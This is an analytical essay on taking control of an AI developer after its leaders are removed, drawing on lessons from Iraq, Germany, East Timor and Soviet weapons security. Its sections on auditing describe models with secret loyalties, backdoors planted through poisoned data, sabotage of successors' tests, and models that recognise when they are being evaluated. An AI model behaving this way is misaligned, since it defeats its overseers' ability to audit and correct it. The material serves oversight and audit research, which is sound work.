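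A council of opposition leaders took over Libya and held an election in July 2012. But the militias that had defeated Gaddafi kept their weapons, and the new government had no army strong enough to disarm them. It put many of them on the public payroll, which gave more men a reason to join. In 2014 the country split between rival governments and returned to civil war. A ceasefire followed in 2020, but Libya did not hold the presidential election planned for December 2021 and still had two governments in 2025.

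The intervention was only partly to blame for this. Libya was already in a civil war when NATO joined, and Gaddafi had kept the regular army weak for decades so that it could not overthrow him. But NATO helped remove the man who held the system together, and it had no plan for who would control the armed groups afterwards. The new government also had no outside force to help it, unlike Panama's, which had American troops.

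### Venezuela, 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. The rest of his government stayed in office. Venezuela's highest court ordered the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over for 90 days, with a possible extension, according to Diario Las Américas' *Delcy Rodríguez, quien habría entregado a Maduro, ocupa presidencia de Venezuela*. Her brother, who headed the legislature, swore her in two days later, and the defence minister backed her.

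Venezuela had a possible equivalent of Endara in Edmundo González, the candidate who the opposition said had won the 2024 election. The electoral council had declared Maduro re-elected without publishing detailed results. González and the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado, said they were ready to govern. President Trump said Machado lacked the country's support and chose to work with Rodríguez. He also warned that Rodríguez would fare worse than Maduro if she did not do the right thing, as WTOP News' *Delcy Rodríguez asume formalmente como presidenta encargada* (2026) reports.

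The government apparatus has so far kept working, but it has not given up power. In May a reporter asked Rodríguez when she would call an election, and she answered, "I don't know, someday" (Gamba 2026, *Venezuela’s acting president deflects questions about elections*). Diosdado Cabello, one of the most powerful figures in Maduro's party, was still interior minister then. Talks with the opposition began in August. They cover a new electoral council, a new supreme court and a proposal to hold regional elections before the presidential one. Machado rejects that sequence.

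Machado returned to Venezuela on 25 October after almost ten months abroad. The next day, a US State Department official described a plan to renew the court and the electoral council and have Rodríguez declare the presidency vacant. The country would then have six months to call elections (reported in El Heraldo's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela*). The department expects Rodríguez to leave office in 2027. On 29 October she promised elections but still gave no date, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). By then she had governed for more than three times the initial 90 days.

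Her speech that day closely fits the theory of two masters. According to la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026), she said some people thought she was conceding too much and others thought she was changing too little, and she insisted that Venezuelans were making the decisions. Two days earlier, Trump had proposed that Venezuela become the 51st American state, which probably did not help her at home.

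She also argued that only someone who knew the state from inside could lead the transition. This may well be true, but it also suits an official of the old government who wants to keep her job. Venezuela has so far avoided a collapse like Libya's, partly because its army and ministries remained intact. It is not yet clear whether it will become a democracy, and ten months is short compared with the decade that Downes and O'Rourke studied.

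### How far does a company resemble a state?

| | State | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| People a new leader needs | Soldiers, police and officials | Researchers, engineers and suppliers of computing power |
| Divided loyalties | To the old ruler, a party or a region | To founders, colleagues or investors; models might also have a secret loyalty |
| Dangerous assets | Weapons | Model weights |
| Population | Millions of people, most of whom cannot easily leave | None; staff and customers can go elsewhere |
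| Army | Usually | None, though its AI systems may be able to attack others |
| Higher court | None that can reliably enforce its rulings | The courts of its home country |

The problem of two masters applies almost unchanged to a company. Suppose the US government installed a new chief executive at an AI developer and told him to keep foreigners away from its best models. Many of the engineers he needed might be foreign, as some of Anthropic's were when the June order shut them out. He could lose his staff if he obeyed and his job if he refused. But a removal that goes wrong at a company is more likely to leave it without staff than to cause an armed conflict, because unhappy engineers resign rather than start a war, as unhappy soldiers might.

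A company can learn only a limited amount from the break-up of an army. Former soldiers can become dangerous because they have weapons and no income. AI researchers can find new jobs quickly, so dismissing them is unlikely to make thousands of them desperate. The greater danger is that a single person could leave with a copy of the weights and do great harm.

A company's AI systems may be the closest thing it has to an army. Unlike unpaid soldiers, who eventually go home, AI agents can keep working for as long as the computers run. They might keep following the instructions of a dismissed leader, or of anyone who has his passwords. Breaking up the organisation around them could then leave them running unsupervised. No study of states has examined this problem, so the comparison can only suggest that it deserves attention.

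These statistics, including the eightfold increase in likelihood, do not apply to removing a chief executive. National wealth and social homogeneity have no useful equivalent in a company, and nobody expects an AI developer to become a democracy.

Removing only a leader often disappoints because much of the organisation stays the same, and this applies to AI developers too. A developer that dismisses its chief executive keeps the same research managers, test environments and weights. The obvious replacement is often a deputy, because few outsiders understand the systems. That deputy may share the old leader's aims or want the old leader back, as Mira Murati did after she replaced Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023.

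*Imperial Designs, Empirical Dilemmas* argues that foreign state-builders have mostly depended on existing institutions, which is one reason they did better in Germany and Japan than in poorer countries. A leading AI developer would start with plenty of expertise, so in that respect it looks more like Germany and Japan. Unlike a country, though, it could lose most of its staff to a competitor in a week.

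The most useful lesson from the restorations is probably that an intervener should look first for someone who already has a right to be in charge. If a faction has seized a company from its board, the board can take over again, and if a thief is running stolen weights, the original developer still has the right to control them. Restorations may do better partly because places with a legitimate successor are often in better condition to begin with. The advantage also disappears if the board itself has abused its power.

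When two people each claim to run a company, a judge can decide between them, and banks, cloud providers and employees then know whose orders to follow. Panama and Venezuela each had a ruler who refused to accept an apparent election defeat, and neither country had a comparable authority above him. A lawful removal at a company should therefore be less disruptive than any of the three interventions.

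But this advantage depends on the government obeying its own courts. If a head of state has seized control of the country's military AI, removing that leader means removing a government, and the findings on civil war apply directly. The findings on relations between states would apply if one country sent troops to seize a developer in another. The more encouraging of these findings concern states that had won a war, and neither the United States nor China could expect to win a war against the other without unbearable losses.

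## What must be secured in the first days after a removal?

Just after a court removes the leaders of an AI developer, they may still have working passwords, and their agents may still be carrying out their orders. Someone may also be about to leave with a copy of the weights. The new controller cannot deal with everything at once, so the six steps below begin with whatever the old leaders could use to undo the later steps. If a system has also escaped, officials have to contain it until they have neutralised it.

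### 1. Freeze credentials and signing keys

Credentials are the passwords and digital tokens that give people and programs access to a company's computers. Anyone who still has them can copy the weights, erase the logs or lock out the new controller. In July 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his managers the passwords to the network that carried most of the city's data. The network kept working, but nobody else could manage it for 12 days, until Childs, who was in jail, gave the passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom.

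The new controller should end every open session, suspend all accounts and reopen only those that somebody can vouch for, starting with the ones that control the company's contracts with cloud providers. The freeze works best if it takes effect just before the old leaders learn of their removal. Changing passwords is not enough, because people who are already logged in often stay logged in and programs use their own tokens. Agents may also have made accounts for themselves, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

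Signing keys are secret numbers that a developer uses to mark its software and models as genuine. A dismissed executive who kept one could send customers an altered model, and their machines would install it as a normal update. The new controller therefore needs new keys and has to make customers' machines stop accepting the old ones. It should not rush to destroy the old keys, though, because some may be needed to decrypt the company's stored weights and logs.

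### 2. Find and count the copies of the weights

Developers keep many legitimate copies of a model on the servers that handle customer requests, in backups and sometimes at partner companies, and each training run also saves unfinished versions. Even an honest owner can miss a copy, as OpenAI did in July. Investigators should compare the company's storage records with its cloud providers' records and bills, because an unexplained bill can lead them to a copy missing from the company's internal lists.

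Investigators can easily recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint, a short number computed from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a compressed or retrained copy won't match. They can also look for large outgoing transfers. A 700-gigabyte model, about the size of DeepSeek-R1, takes roughly an hour and a half to send at one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed it would take six and a half days, but the traffic would be much harder to notice. Someone could also have carried the file out on a portable drive.

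The count is therefore a minimum, but it is still useful because the new controller can guard the known copies and cut off access to most of them on the same day.

### 3. Preserve the logs

Logs record who gave which orders and where copies of the system went, and a court may need them to decide whether the removal was justified. Many computer systems delete old logs automatically, so someone has to switch off deletion in the first hours, while others are still searching for copies. An independent expert should then put the logs on storage that nobody can overwrite, and keep a list of everyone who handles them. Investigators should copy a suspect machine's working memory before restarting it, because a restart wipes that memory, which may contain the only trace of a running agent.

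Company staff will have read very little of the logs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's figures that the company's staff review about 0.0001 per cent or less of what its agents do. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Other developers may differ, but a new controller should expect to find events in the logs that no one noticed at the time.

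The training data and training code need the same protection, since auditors will want them later. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that developers keep tamper-proof logs and records of where their training data came from. It cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. An auditor who read a random sample of a huge dataset would probably miss the malicious documents.

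### 4. Keep essential services running on another model

If a model that hospitals or payment firms depend on goes offline, they will press the new controller to switch it back on before anyone has checked it. Failures of shared software can do a lot of damage within hours. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, forcing hospitals to postpone operations and airlines to cancel thousands of flights.

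An earlier model from the same developer is usually the quickest replacement, because customers' software can often use it with few changes. It should predate the first suspicious event by as much as customers can tolerate, since investigators may discover that the trouble began earlier than they thought. If nobody can tell when the trouble began, a model from another developer is safer, but customers would have to test it with their own software first.

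Sometimes neither option will work, and the suspect model has to keep serving a few customers. It should then have no internet access, and a person should approve any action that cannot be undone.

### 5. Keep the people who understand the system

The employees who run storage, keys and monitoring know where stray copies of the models are and which alarms matter. There are probably only a few dozen of them even at a large developer, so the new controller can afford to pay them well. On the first day they need to know that their salaries will continue and whom they report to. They also need a promise that they will not be fired merely for telling investigators about an unauthorised copy.

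Some of the people most useful for securing the systems may have helped the old leaders do what led to the removal. They can explain the systems while an outsider types the commands. No one, whether existing staff or newcomer, should be able to move weights or change keys alone. Deciding who may stay permanently can wait until the emergency is over.

### 6. Check the model before trusting it

New managers can change a model's written instructions in minutes, but its trained dispositions are in the weights, which a removal does not change. A model secretly loyal to a dismissed chief executive could keep serving him even if he had no password and never sent it another order.

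The problem can also spread to models that the old leaders never touched. Developers use their current models to write code, produce training data and test the next generation. Forethought fears that a disloyal model would use this work to pass its loyalty on to later models. Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar cycle without any plotter, in which a model whose aims differ from its developer's influences the training of its successor and sabotages the tests that would expose it. A suspect model should therefore not audit itself or help train its replacement.

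A milder case of hidden allegiance has already occurred. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, reports that one leading model in public use systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

Forethought wants auditors to examine the model, its training data and its training code. The data may matter most, because *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box testing did not reveal a narrow secret loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served, whereas checking the training data did turn up planted examples. After a removal, auditors can demand the data and have an obvious suspect, though the model could be loyal to someone else.

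### How well do auditors find hidden objectives?

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which are AI systems that score a model's answers during training. One invented bias favoured recipes with chocolate, so the model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. They also trained the model to conceal what it was doing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that four human teams then investigated it.

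Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model, much as a customer would, and failed to find it. Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, but the result is a good reason to give auditors everything the company has.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers trained the models not to confess, then let an AI investigator question each one and make ten guesses. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue. On the hardest group of models,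 the average across all tools was 22 per cent.

A later method did slightly better on the same 56 models. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The investigator succeeded 59 per cent of the time with this add-on. It produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, though an auditor would still have to pick that description out from the wrong ones. On a replica of the model from the 2025 game, its descriptions covered 16 of 52 behaviours but never included the objective behind them.

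Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable sentences. An auditor with the tool but without the training data uncovered a hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of trials, compared with under 3 per cent without the tool, even when the auditor had other ways to look inside the model. The sentences sometimes contain made-up details, so auditors need to confirm them.

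A real audit may do better than these low figures suggest, because it can combine several tools with human judgment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a researcher and an automated agent five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The researcher sorted all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone would have caught only one saboteur, because it found incriminating behaviour in the other two but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The test was fairly easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

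### What a clean audit does not prove

A clean audit makes a hidden loyalty less likely, but often by less than one might expect. Suppose investigators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has one. If their audit catches 59 per cent of such loyalties and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. If it catches only 22 per cent, the chance falls to about 16 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is invented, and the detection rates come from audits of models that researchers altered in narrow ways. Sheshadri and colleagues think such models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems arose naturally.

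A model may also behave well because it can tell it is being tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no sabotage when it gave several models safety research to do, but models could reliably distinguish alignment tests from ordinary use when asked. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic used its sentence-writing tool and found signs 16 per cent of the time that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never said so.

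Audits have missed serious problems. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave it no warning of the misalignment behind its models' break-ins. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned from ordinary ones. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, partly because the auditing games cited in the report had failed to catch a test model of similar strength.

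An audit applies only to the version the auditors examined, so the new controller should check that the servers are running a file with the same fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne argue that even then certainty may never be possible, and that developers should monitor models in use and block harmful actions. A model that passes the audit should return first to work where mistakes can be undone. Its monitors should not be built from the same model, because they might share its loyalty.

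### Soviet weapons after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Long-range weapons were in four new countries: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Their governments could barely pay the people who guarded and designed the weapons. The US Congress had just passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Defense Department spend $400 million to help secure and destroy the weapons.

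The Nunn–Lugar programme paid for secure railway wagons, protective containers and armoured blankets to move warheads safely. It also paid for better security at storage sites and for cutting up missiles, bombers and submarines. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia. By 2013 the programme's totals were about 7,600 strategic warheads deactivated, more than 900 intercontinental missiles destroyed and 33 missile submarines scrapped. Arms treaties would have required some of these cuts anyway, and the totals do not measure how many thefts the programme prevented.

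Some of the most dangerous material was outside the main weapons sites. Kazakhstan had about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a poorly protected store at a metals factory, and its government asked the United States for help. In November 1994, American aircraft flew the uranium to Delaware, and trucks took it to Tennessee. A new controller at an AI company will similarly depend on people who know about forgotten copies of the company's systems and are willing to mention them.

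The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia also agreed in 1992 to set up a science centre in Moscow, which began funding projects in 1994. A second centre followed in Kyiv. The centres paid weapons researchers to do civilian work, usually at their existing institutes, to give them less reason to sell their skills abroad. About 58,000 former weapons scientists had taken part by the early 2010s.

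Some evidence suggests that this helped. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were less willing. The grants may not explain all of the difference, because scientists who sought them may have been less interested in such jobs to begin with.

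A modest grant would not keep AI engineers, who can easily move to a competitor. But the centres let people continue useful research among colleagues they knew, and an AI company's new controller could offer its engineers the same.

### Tuwaitha and Al Qaqaa

When the United States removed Iraq's government in 2003, it did not secure some of the country's most sensitive sites. Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, held about 500 tonnes of uranium that the IAEA had inventoried and sealed. The Iraqi guards fled during the invasion, and looters got in before American troops guarded the site properly. Local people emptied uranium from barrels onto the ground and took the barrels home to store water. When inspectors returned in June, they accounted for nearly all the uranium but concluded that at least 10 kilograms of uranium compounds could have been lost.

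Al Qaqaa, a weapons complex south of Baghdad, had about 340 tonnes of powerful explosives. Inspectors last checked the seals in March 2003. American units passed through in April but did not stay to guard the bunkers, and in October 2004 Iraq's new government reported that looters had taken the explosives. At least some were probably still there after Saddam Hussein's government fell, although the Pentagon suggested that his forces might have moved them before the Americans arrived. On 18 April 2003, a television crew with American soldiers filmed what appeared to be sealed explosives at the site.

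The IAEA's lists showed what was missing from both sites, but its lists and seals could not stop looters. The intervener needed guards ready to stay at each site from the moment it arrived. An intervener taking control from an AI developer would likewise need people ready to take over the keys, cloud accounts and data centres at the same time. If this is arranged only after the removal is announced, someone could have hours to copy the model weights.

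Counting can reveal a stolen warhead but not stolen weights. An inspector who expects 100 warheads and finds 99 knows that one is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and may leave no trace at all if they could also alter the logs. The new controller can therefore never announce that every copy is safe, whereas Ukraine could announce in 1996 that its last warhead had left the country. The controller has to plan for the possibility that a copy is outside its control, for instance by warning cloud companies and fixing software flaws the model is known to be able to exploit.

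### Delete, seal or study?

| Choice | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the weights | Nobody can steal or misuse them later | The evidence is gone, while unknown copies remain |
| Seal them | Courts and investigators can return to them | A future custodian may open them for its own purposes |
| Keep them for study | Researchers can find out what went wrong | People have to run the model, which creates chances for theft or escape |

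Deleting a dangerous model is attractive if only one copy exists, but the new controller will rarely be sure of that. If another copy turns up, the controller will need the original to work out what the model can do. A full seal can also hinder an investigation, as when it kept outside investigators from questioning the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

Governments have faced a similar choice over smallpox. After its eradication, they agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and they have argued for decades about whether to destroy it. Those who want to keep it say researchers need it to develop treatments in case someone else has a secret stock. In 2014, workers found six forgotten vials in a storeroom near Washington, so the official count had been wrong even in a country trying to follow the rules.

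The best default is probably to seal one complete set of weights, with the training data and logs, and to delete surplus copies after recording their fingerprints. Researchers could study one more copy on isolated machines, for a limited time and with a written purpose. A court could consider deleting the last copies once the legal cases are over and nobody still needs them as evidence.

Neither the old leaders nor the intervener alone should hold the sealed set, because either could use a strategic system for its own ends. A court-appointed custodian could store the encrypted file while other bodies each hold part of the key. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, already requires at least three of seven outside keyholders to be present before anyone can use the master key that protects that system. For an AI model, the keyholders might include the court, a technical institute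 and the company's lawful owners. Any three of five could open the seal, so no keyholder could use the model alone or block an investigation by refusing to turn up.

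## How are institutions rebuilt, and who from the old organisation stays?

Securing the weights and paying the engineers to stay for a few weeks are only temporary measures. The new controller then has to build an organisation that is less likely to lose control again, and vet the old staff, which means deciding, person by person or by category, who may stay for good. Occupying powers have vetted whole governments, and the best-known failure is Iraq in 2003.

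### Iraq's two orders

After the invasion, the American diplomat Paul Bremer governed Iraq as head of the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA). His first formal act, on 16 May 2003, was Order 1, the CPA's *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003), which banned the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party from public employment. It also required interviews with the top three layers of managers in every ministry, university, hospital and other public body. Bremer explained in a later memo, the CPA's *De-Ba'athification* (2003), that managers found to be full party members lost their jobs even if they held a lower party rank.

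Nobody knew how many people de-Ba'athification would affect. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the war, British officials thought the top three ranks of the Ba'ath Party contained about 5,000 people, and the top four 30,000 or more. American intelligence put the top four at about 20,000, which Bremer understood to be 1 per cent of all members, implying a party of two million. The inquiry's *De-Ba'athification* records that British defence intelligence had estimated 600,000 to 700,000 members the year before.

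Including the fourth rank therefore made the purge about six times as large, according to the British figures. John Sawers, the British envoy, at first wanted to stop at three. He admitted he did not know Iraq well enough to say "the level at which real evil began". Iraqi politicians, many of them back from exile, argued for four and persuaded both Sawers and Bremer.

On 23 May, Bremer issued Order 2, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003), which abolished the armed forces, the defence ministry, the intelligence services and the National Olympic Committee. The defence ministry alone had about 400,000 employees, more than ten times as many people as Order 1 covered. Bremer treated every officer from colonel upwards as a senior party member unless the officer could prove otherwise. Those officers got nothing, and the rest were to get a single payment of about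 a month's wages.

In a memo four days before the order, Bremer warned that cutting off all military pensioners could lead to serious discontent, terrorism and crime, and he recommended that most pensions continue. But he noted that the CPA had no lists of the ministry's employees, so payments would be late. He spared the Interior Ministry for the time being because he needed its police. A month after the order, following protests by unpaid soldiers, the CPA announced monthly payments to most of them.

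Order 1 allowed exemptions. The review committees considered whether an applicant would denounce the party, had exceptional qualifications, had joined only to keep a job, or was indispensable to the coalition. The listed factors did not include whether the applicant had harmed anyone, because separate criminal investigations covered that. The committees were slow, and in Kirkuk the American commander, Raymond Odierno, pardoned teachers and doctors on his own authority.

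In November 2003 the CPA handed the whole process to Iraq's Governing Council, a body of politicians it had appointed. The council's commission cancelled every exemption and extended the ban from public jobs to public life more widely. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Odierno warned that decisions of this kind got his soldiers killed. Members of the fourth rank could not return to their jobs until a new law in 2008, which still barred them from senior or sensitive posts, according to the Middle East Institute.

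### How much damage did the orders do?

The Iraq Inquiry concluded that Order 1 left Iraq short of administrators and added to the number of unemployed and disaffected people who fed the insurgency. It thought that limiting the purge to the top three ranks could have been far less damaging. The International Center for Transitional Justice's *Lessons of De-Baathification in Iraq* (2013) goes further and says the purge led to the collapse of many state functions.

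Andy Bearpark, the CPA's director of operations, told the Inquiry that the purge of Ba'athists had less severe effects than critics claim, though he admitted he had no evidence for this. Ali Allawi, later an Iraqi minister, thought the early dismissals were mostly clear-cut. In polls that summer, more than 94 per cent of Iraqis wanted at least some Ba'athists removed from office. According to a later RAND history, only about 10,000 people left office in the first three months.

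By the time Bremer issued Order 2, the Iraqi conscripts had gone home and looters had stripped the barracks, so his defenders say there was no army left to dissolve. But American officers had been talking to Iraqi commanders about recalling some units, and the order ended that option. Several hundred thousand trained men also learned from the order that they had lost their rank and income, weeks before anyone could pay them.

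No one can say how much of the insurgency the orders caused, because Iraq also had too few foreign troops, open borders and unguarded arms dumps, and we can't observe what would have happened if the army had stayed. British intelligence judged in 2007 that the Ba'ath Party itself had only marginal influence on the Sunni insurgency. That weakens the idea that the party was plotting its return, but Sunnis who felt shut out could still support the insurgents without belonging to the party. Some of the harm also came from the way politicians applied Order 1 after the November handover, which makes the effect of the order itself harder to judge. The case against Order 2 is probably stronger than the case against Order 1, because Order 2 affected far more people, most of them with military training.

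### Germany and Japan

After 1945 the American authorities in Germany also began by dismissing people by category. They removed officials who had joined the Nazi Party before May 1937 or held senior posts, and by early 1946 about two-fifths of public officials in their zone had lost their jobs. The administration could hardly work. In March 1946 the Americans handed the process to German tribunals, which were to judge each person and place them in one of five groups, from major offenders to the exonerated. More than 13 million adults filled in a questionnaire.

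The tribunals decided roughly 950,000 cases and classed fewer than 2,000 people as major offenders. They often took the easy cases first to reduce the backlog, so they judged minor party members while opinion was still severe and some serious offenders after it had softened. A 1951 law let most of the dismissed officials return. In Bavaria that year, 94 per cent of judges and prosecutors were former Nazis, according to Judt's *Postwar* (2005).

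West Germany nevertheless became a stable democracy. This may be because the purge hardly mattered, or because keeping the old officials out for a few years, with foreign troops present, gave new parties and courts time to establish themselves. The history doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, victims of the regime had to appear before judges who had served it.

In Japan, the Americans governed through the existing ministries. Their purge, which began in January 1946, removed about 210,000 people by category, but about four-fifths were military officers and fewer than 2,000 were career civil servants. The army and navy ministries became demobilisation ministries and discharged their own men, using the personnel lists they already held. In Iraq, Bremer had to look for the soldiers' names because he had dismissed the people who might have had such lists.

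Keeping Japan's bureaucracy left officials who had managed the war economy in office, and they slowed some reforms. Ichiro Hatoyama, a politician whom the Americans had purged, became prime minister in 1954. Japan was an easier case than Iraq, because its emperor had ordered the surrender and its government was still functioning.

### Rank or conduct

Removing people by rank is fast and needs little evidence beyond a membership list, but it also removes people who joined to keep a job and misses those who did harm from a junior post. Removing people by conduct makes fewer of these mistakes. With hundreds of thousands of cases, however, it takes years, as the German tribunals found, and the intervener has to keep the institution running in the meantime.

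An AI developer is small enough to decide who stays by looking at each person's conduct. Even a large one has a few thousand employees, and probably fewer than a hundred of them could start a major training run, move weights or switch off monitoring. Investigators could examine all of these people within months, and the logs may record what each of them did.

Job titles are a poor guide to who holds power at such a company. The academic Toby Dodge told the British government in 2003 that informal networks had come to matter more in Iraq than party membership, and the same may be true of a laboratory where a junior engineer holds an administrator password. The first-day freeze on access should therefore apply regardless of title, and later decisions about who keeps their job should be based on conduct. Suspending an innocent person's access for a month does little harm, but dismissing them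 may send them to a rival for good.

David Manning, the British prime minister's foreign policy adviser, suggested that Iraqis stay in their jobs until their record showed them to be a liability. That rule is sensible for most of a developer's staff but too generous for the few who could copy or retrain a strategic system. Those few should have to show that they can be trusted before they get their access back.

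### East Timor: full authority with an end in view

In East Timor, outsiders had to build a government almost from nothing. In August 1999, 78.5 per cent of voters chose independence from Indonesia. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed well over a thousand people and destroyed most of the territory's public buildings. The Indonesian officials who had held most of the senior posts left.

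In October the UN Security Council set up a transitional administration, a temporary government run by an outside body until local institutions take over. Its head, Sérgio Vieira de Mello, could make laws, run the executive and administer justice. The East Timorese had voted for independence, so the mission's goal was clear. In August 2001 they elected an assembly, which wrote a constitution, and the country became independent on 20 May 2002.

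The mission kept to its purpose but left the security forces and courts weak. It formed an army from former guerrillas and a police force that included officers who had served Indonesia, and the two forces distrusted each other. In 2006 the government dismissed nearly 600 soldiers, about two-fifths of the army, after they left their barracks over alleged discrimination. Fighting drove some 150,000 people from their homes, and foreign troops came back. UN-backed prosecutors had charged nearly 400 people over the violence of 1999, but most of the accused were in Indonesia, which did not hand them over.

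An administrator of an AI developer could make a similar mistake by writing a charter and appointing a board on schedule while the teams that monitor the models are still in conflict with the teams that train them. The administrator could report every item complete and leave before the problems appeared.

### What makes rebuilding work?

*America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn, Crane and colleagues, 2003), a RAND study, compared seven American-led efforts from Germany to Afghanistan. It found that the most important factor an intervener can control is effort, measured in troops, money and time. Kosovo had about 20 foreign soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. Per person, it received 25 times as much money and 50 times as many troops as Afghanistan. At Kosovo's rate, Iraq would have needed about 500,000 soldiers, but the coalition had roughly a third of that. None of the seven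 efforts produced a lasting democracy in under five years.

Seven cases are too few to prove the rule, and Japan is an exception, with only about five soldiers per 1,000 people. Governments also send more troops where they care more about the outcome, and they may try harder there in other ways. But the finding still gives planners a reason to measure their resources relative to the size of the task.

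For an AI developer, the size of an outside review team should be judged against how much its models do, not how many staff it has. Reading all of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag each week would take about 417 full-time reviewers, at ten minutes per transcript. Reading a random 1 per cent sample would take about four. An outside team of three or four could therefore form a fair picture of what the monitors usually flag, but it would probably miss a rare and serious case unless it could also choose what to read.

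Money and people still have to go to the right things in the right order. In *At War's End*, Paris (2004) examined 14 peacebuilding missions launched between 1989 and 1999 and concluded that several had held elections and opened markets too early. Angola voted in 1992 while both sides still had armies, and the loser went back to war. Paris wants interveners to build courts, police and other working institutions first. His critics reply that an unelected government will find reasons to postpone the vote. Both arguments have some merit, and setting a fixed date for the vote would meet part of the criticism.

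A deeper objection is that outsiders cannot supply legitimacy at all. Jarat Chopra, who resigned from the UN mission in East Timor, complained in *The UN's Kingdom of East Timor* (2000) that the mission governed the Timorese without sharing power with them. Weinstein argues in *Autonomous Recovery and International Intervention in Comparative Perspective* (2005) that some states, such as Uganda, recovered from war without a large outside mission because their rulers had to raise taxes and win support at home, which led them to build stronger institutions. His cases are few, and other countries left to themselves kept fighting.

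A company's legitimacy comes from simpler sources, mainly its owners' title and the law. A court can supply or confirm much of that legitimacy, but it can't make engineers believe in a new safety rule. If outsiders write the rules alone, staff may follow them only while someone is watching, so the people who will apply the rules should help draft them.

### What a crisis leaves behind

Rebuilding one company may achieve little if the rules around it stay the same. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) asked when a crisis produces lasting international rules. They found that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones from nothing.

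Chatham House compares three cases, including the financial crisis of 2007–08. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed then and could act within days. Later reforms included stricter capital rules for banks and a scoring system that automatically triggers closer supervision of any bank that scores above a set threshold. The new Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators, succeeded an older forum.

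The WannaCry attack of May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response and gained influence as a result. The attack changed much less internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction. Covid-19 was by far the worst of the three, with over seven million recorded deaths, yet governments improvised separately. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and countries argued over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines.

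Three cases chosen for their variety offer only suggestive evidence. They also show that having an institution is not enough, since the World Health Organization was almost 70 years older than Britain's cyber centre and had much less effect. An institution seems to need powers, staff and trust when the crisis begins. Wilkinson and colleagues also mention legitimate authority and matching incentives among governments.

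Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in advance, as American officials did with a text on refrigerant gases years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. It also recommends keeping emergency powers under judicial control and making AI safety institutes technical authorities with a formal role in emergencies. America's testing centre is a doubtful candidate for that role for now, because companies may not trust it to be independent of the White House.

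### The parts of a rebuilt AI developer

A new charter should correct the fault that caused the removal. If the chief executive could overrule every safety decision, the charter should divide authority over training and release. A research director could propose a large training run and a safety director would have to approve it, with neither able to dismiss the other. Only the board could overrule a refusal, by a large majority, and it would have to publish its reasons. The company's directors should not also sit on the body that supervises it, as most of OpenAI's directors did in 2025.

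Outside evaluators need lasting access to logs, staff and models, and the right to publish. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only some of this. An investigation after an incident should also be separate from deciding who pays damages. American law keeps air-crash investigators' reports out of damages trials, partly so that witnesses will speak freely. Under a similar rule, victims of an AI incident would have to get their evidence from the underlying logs.

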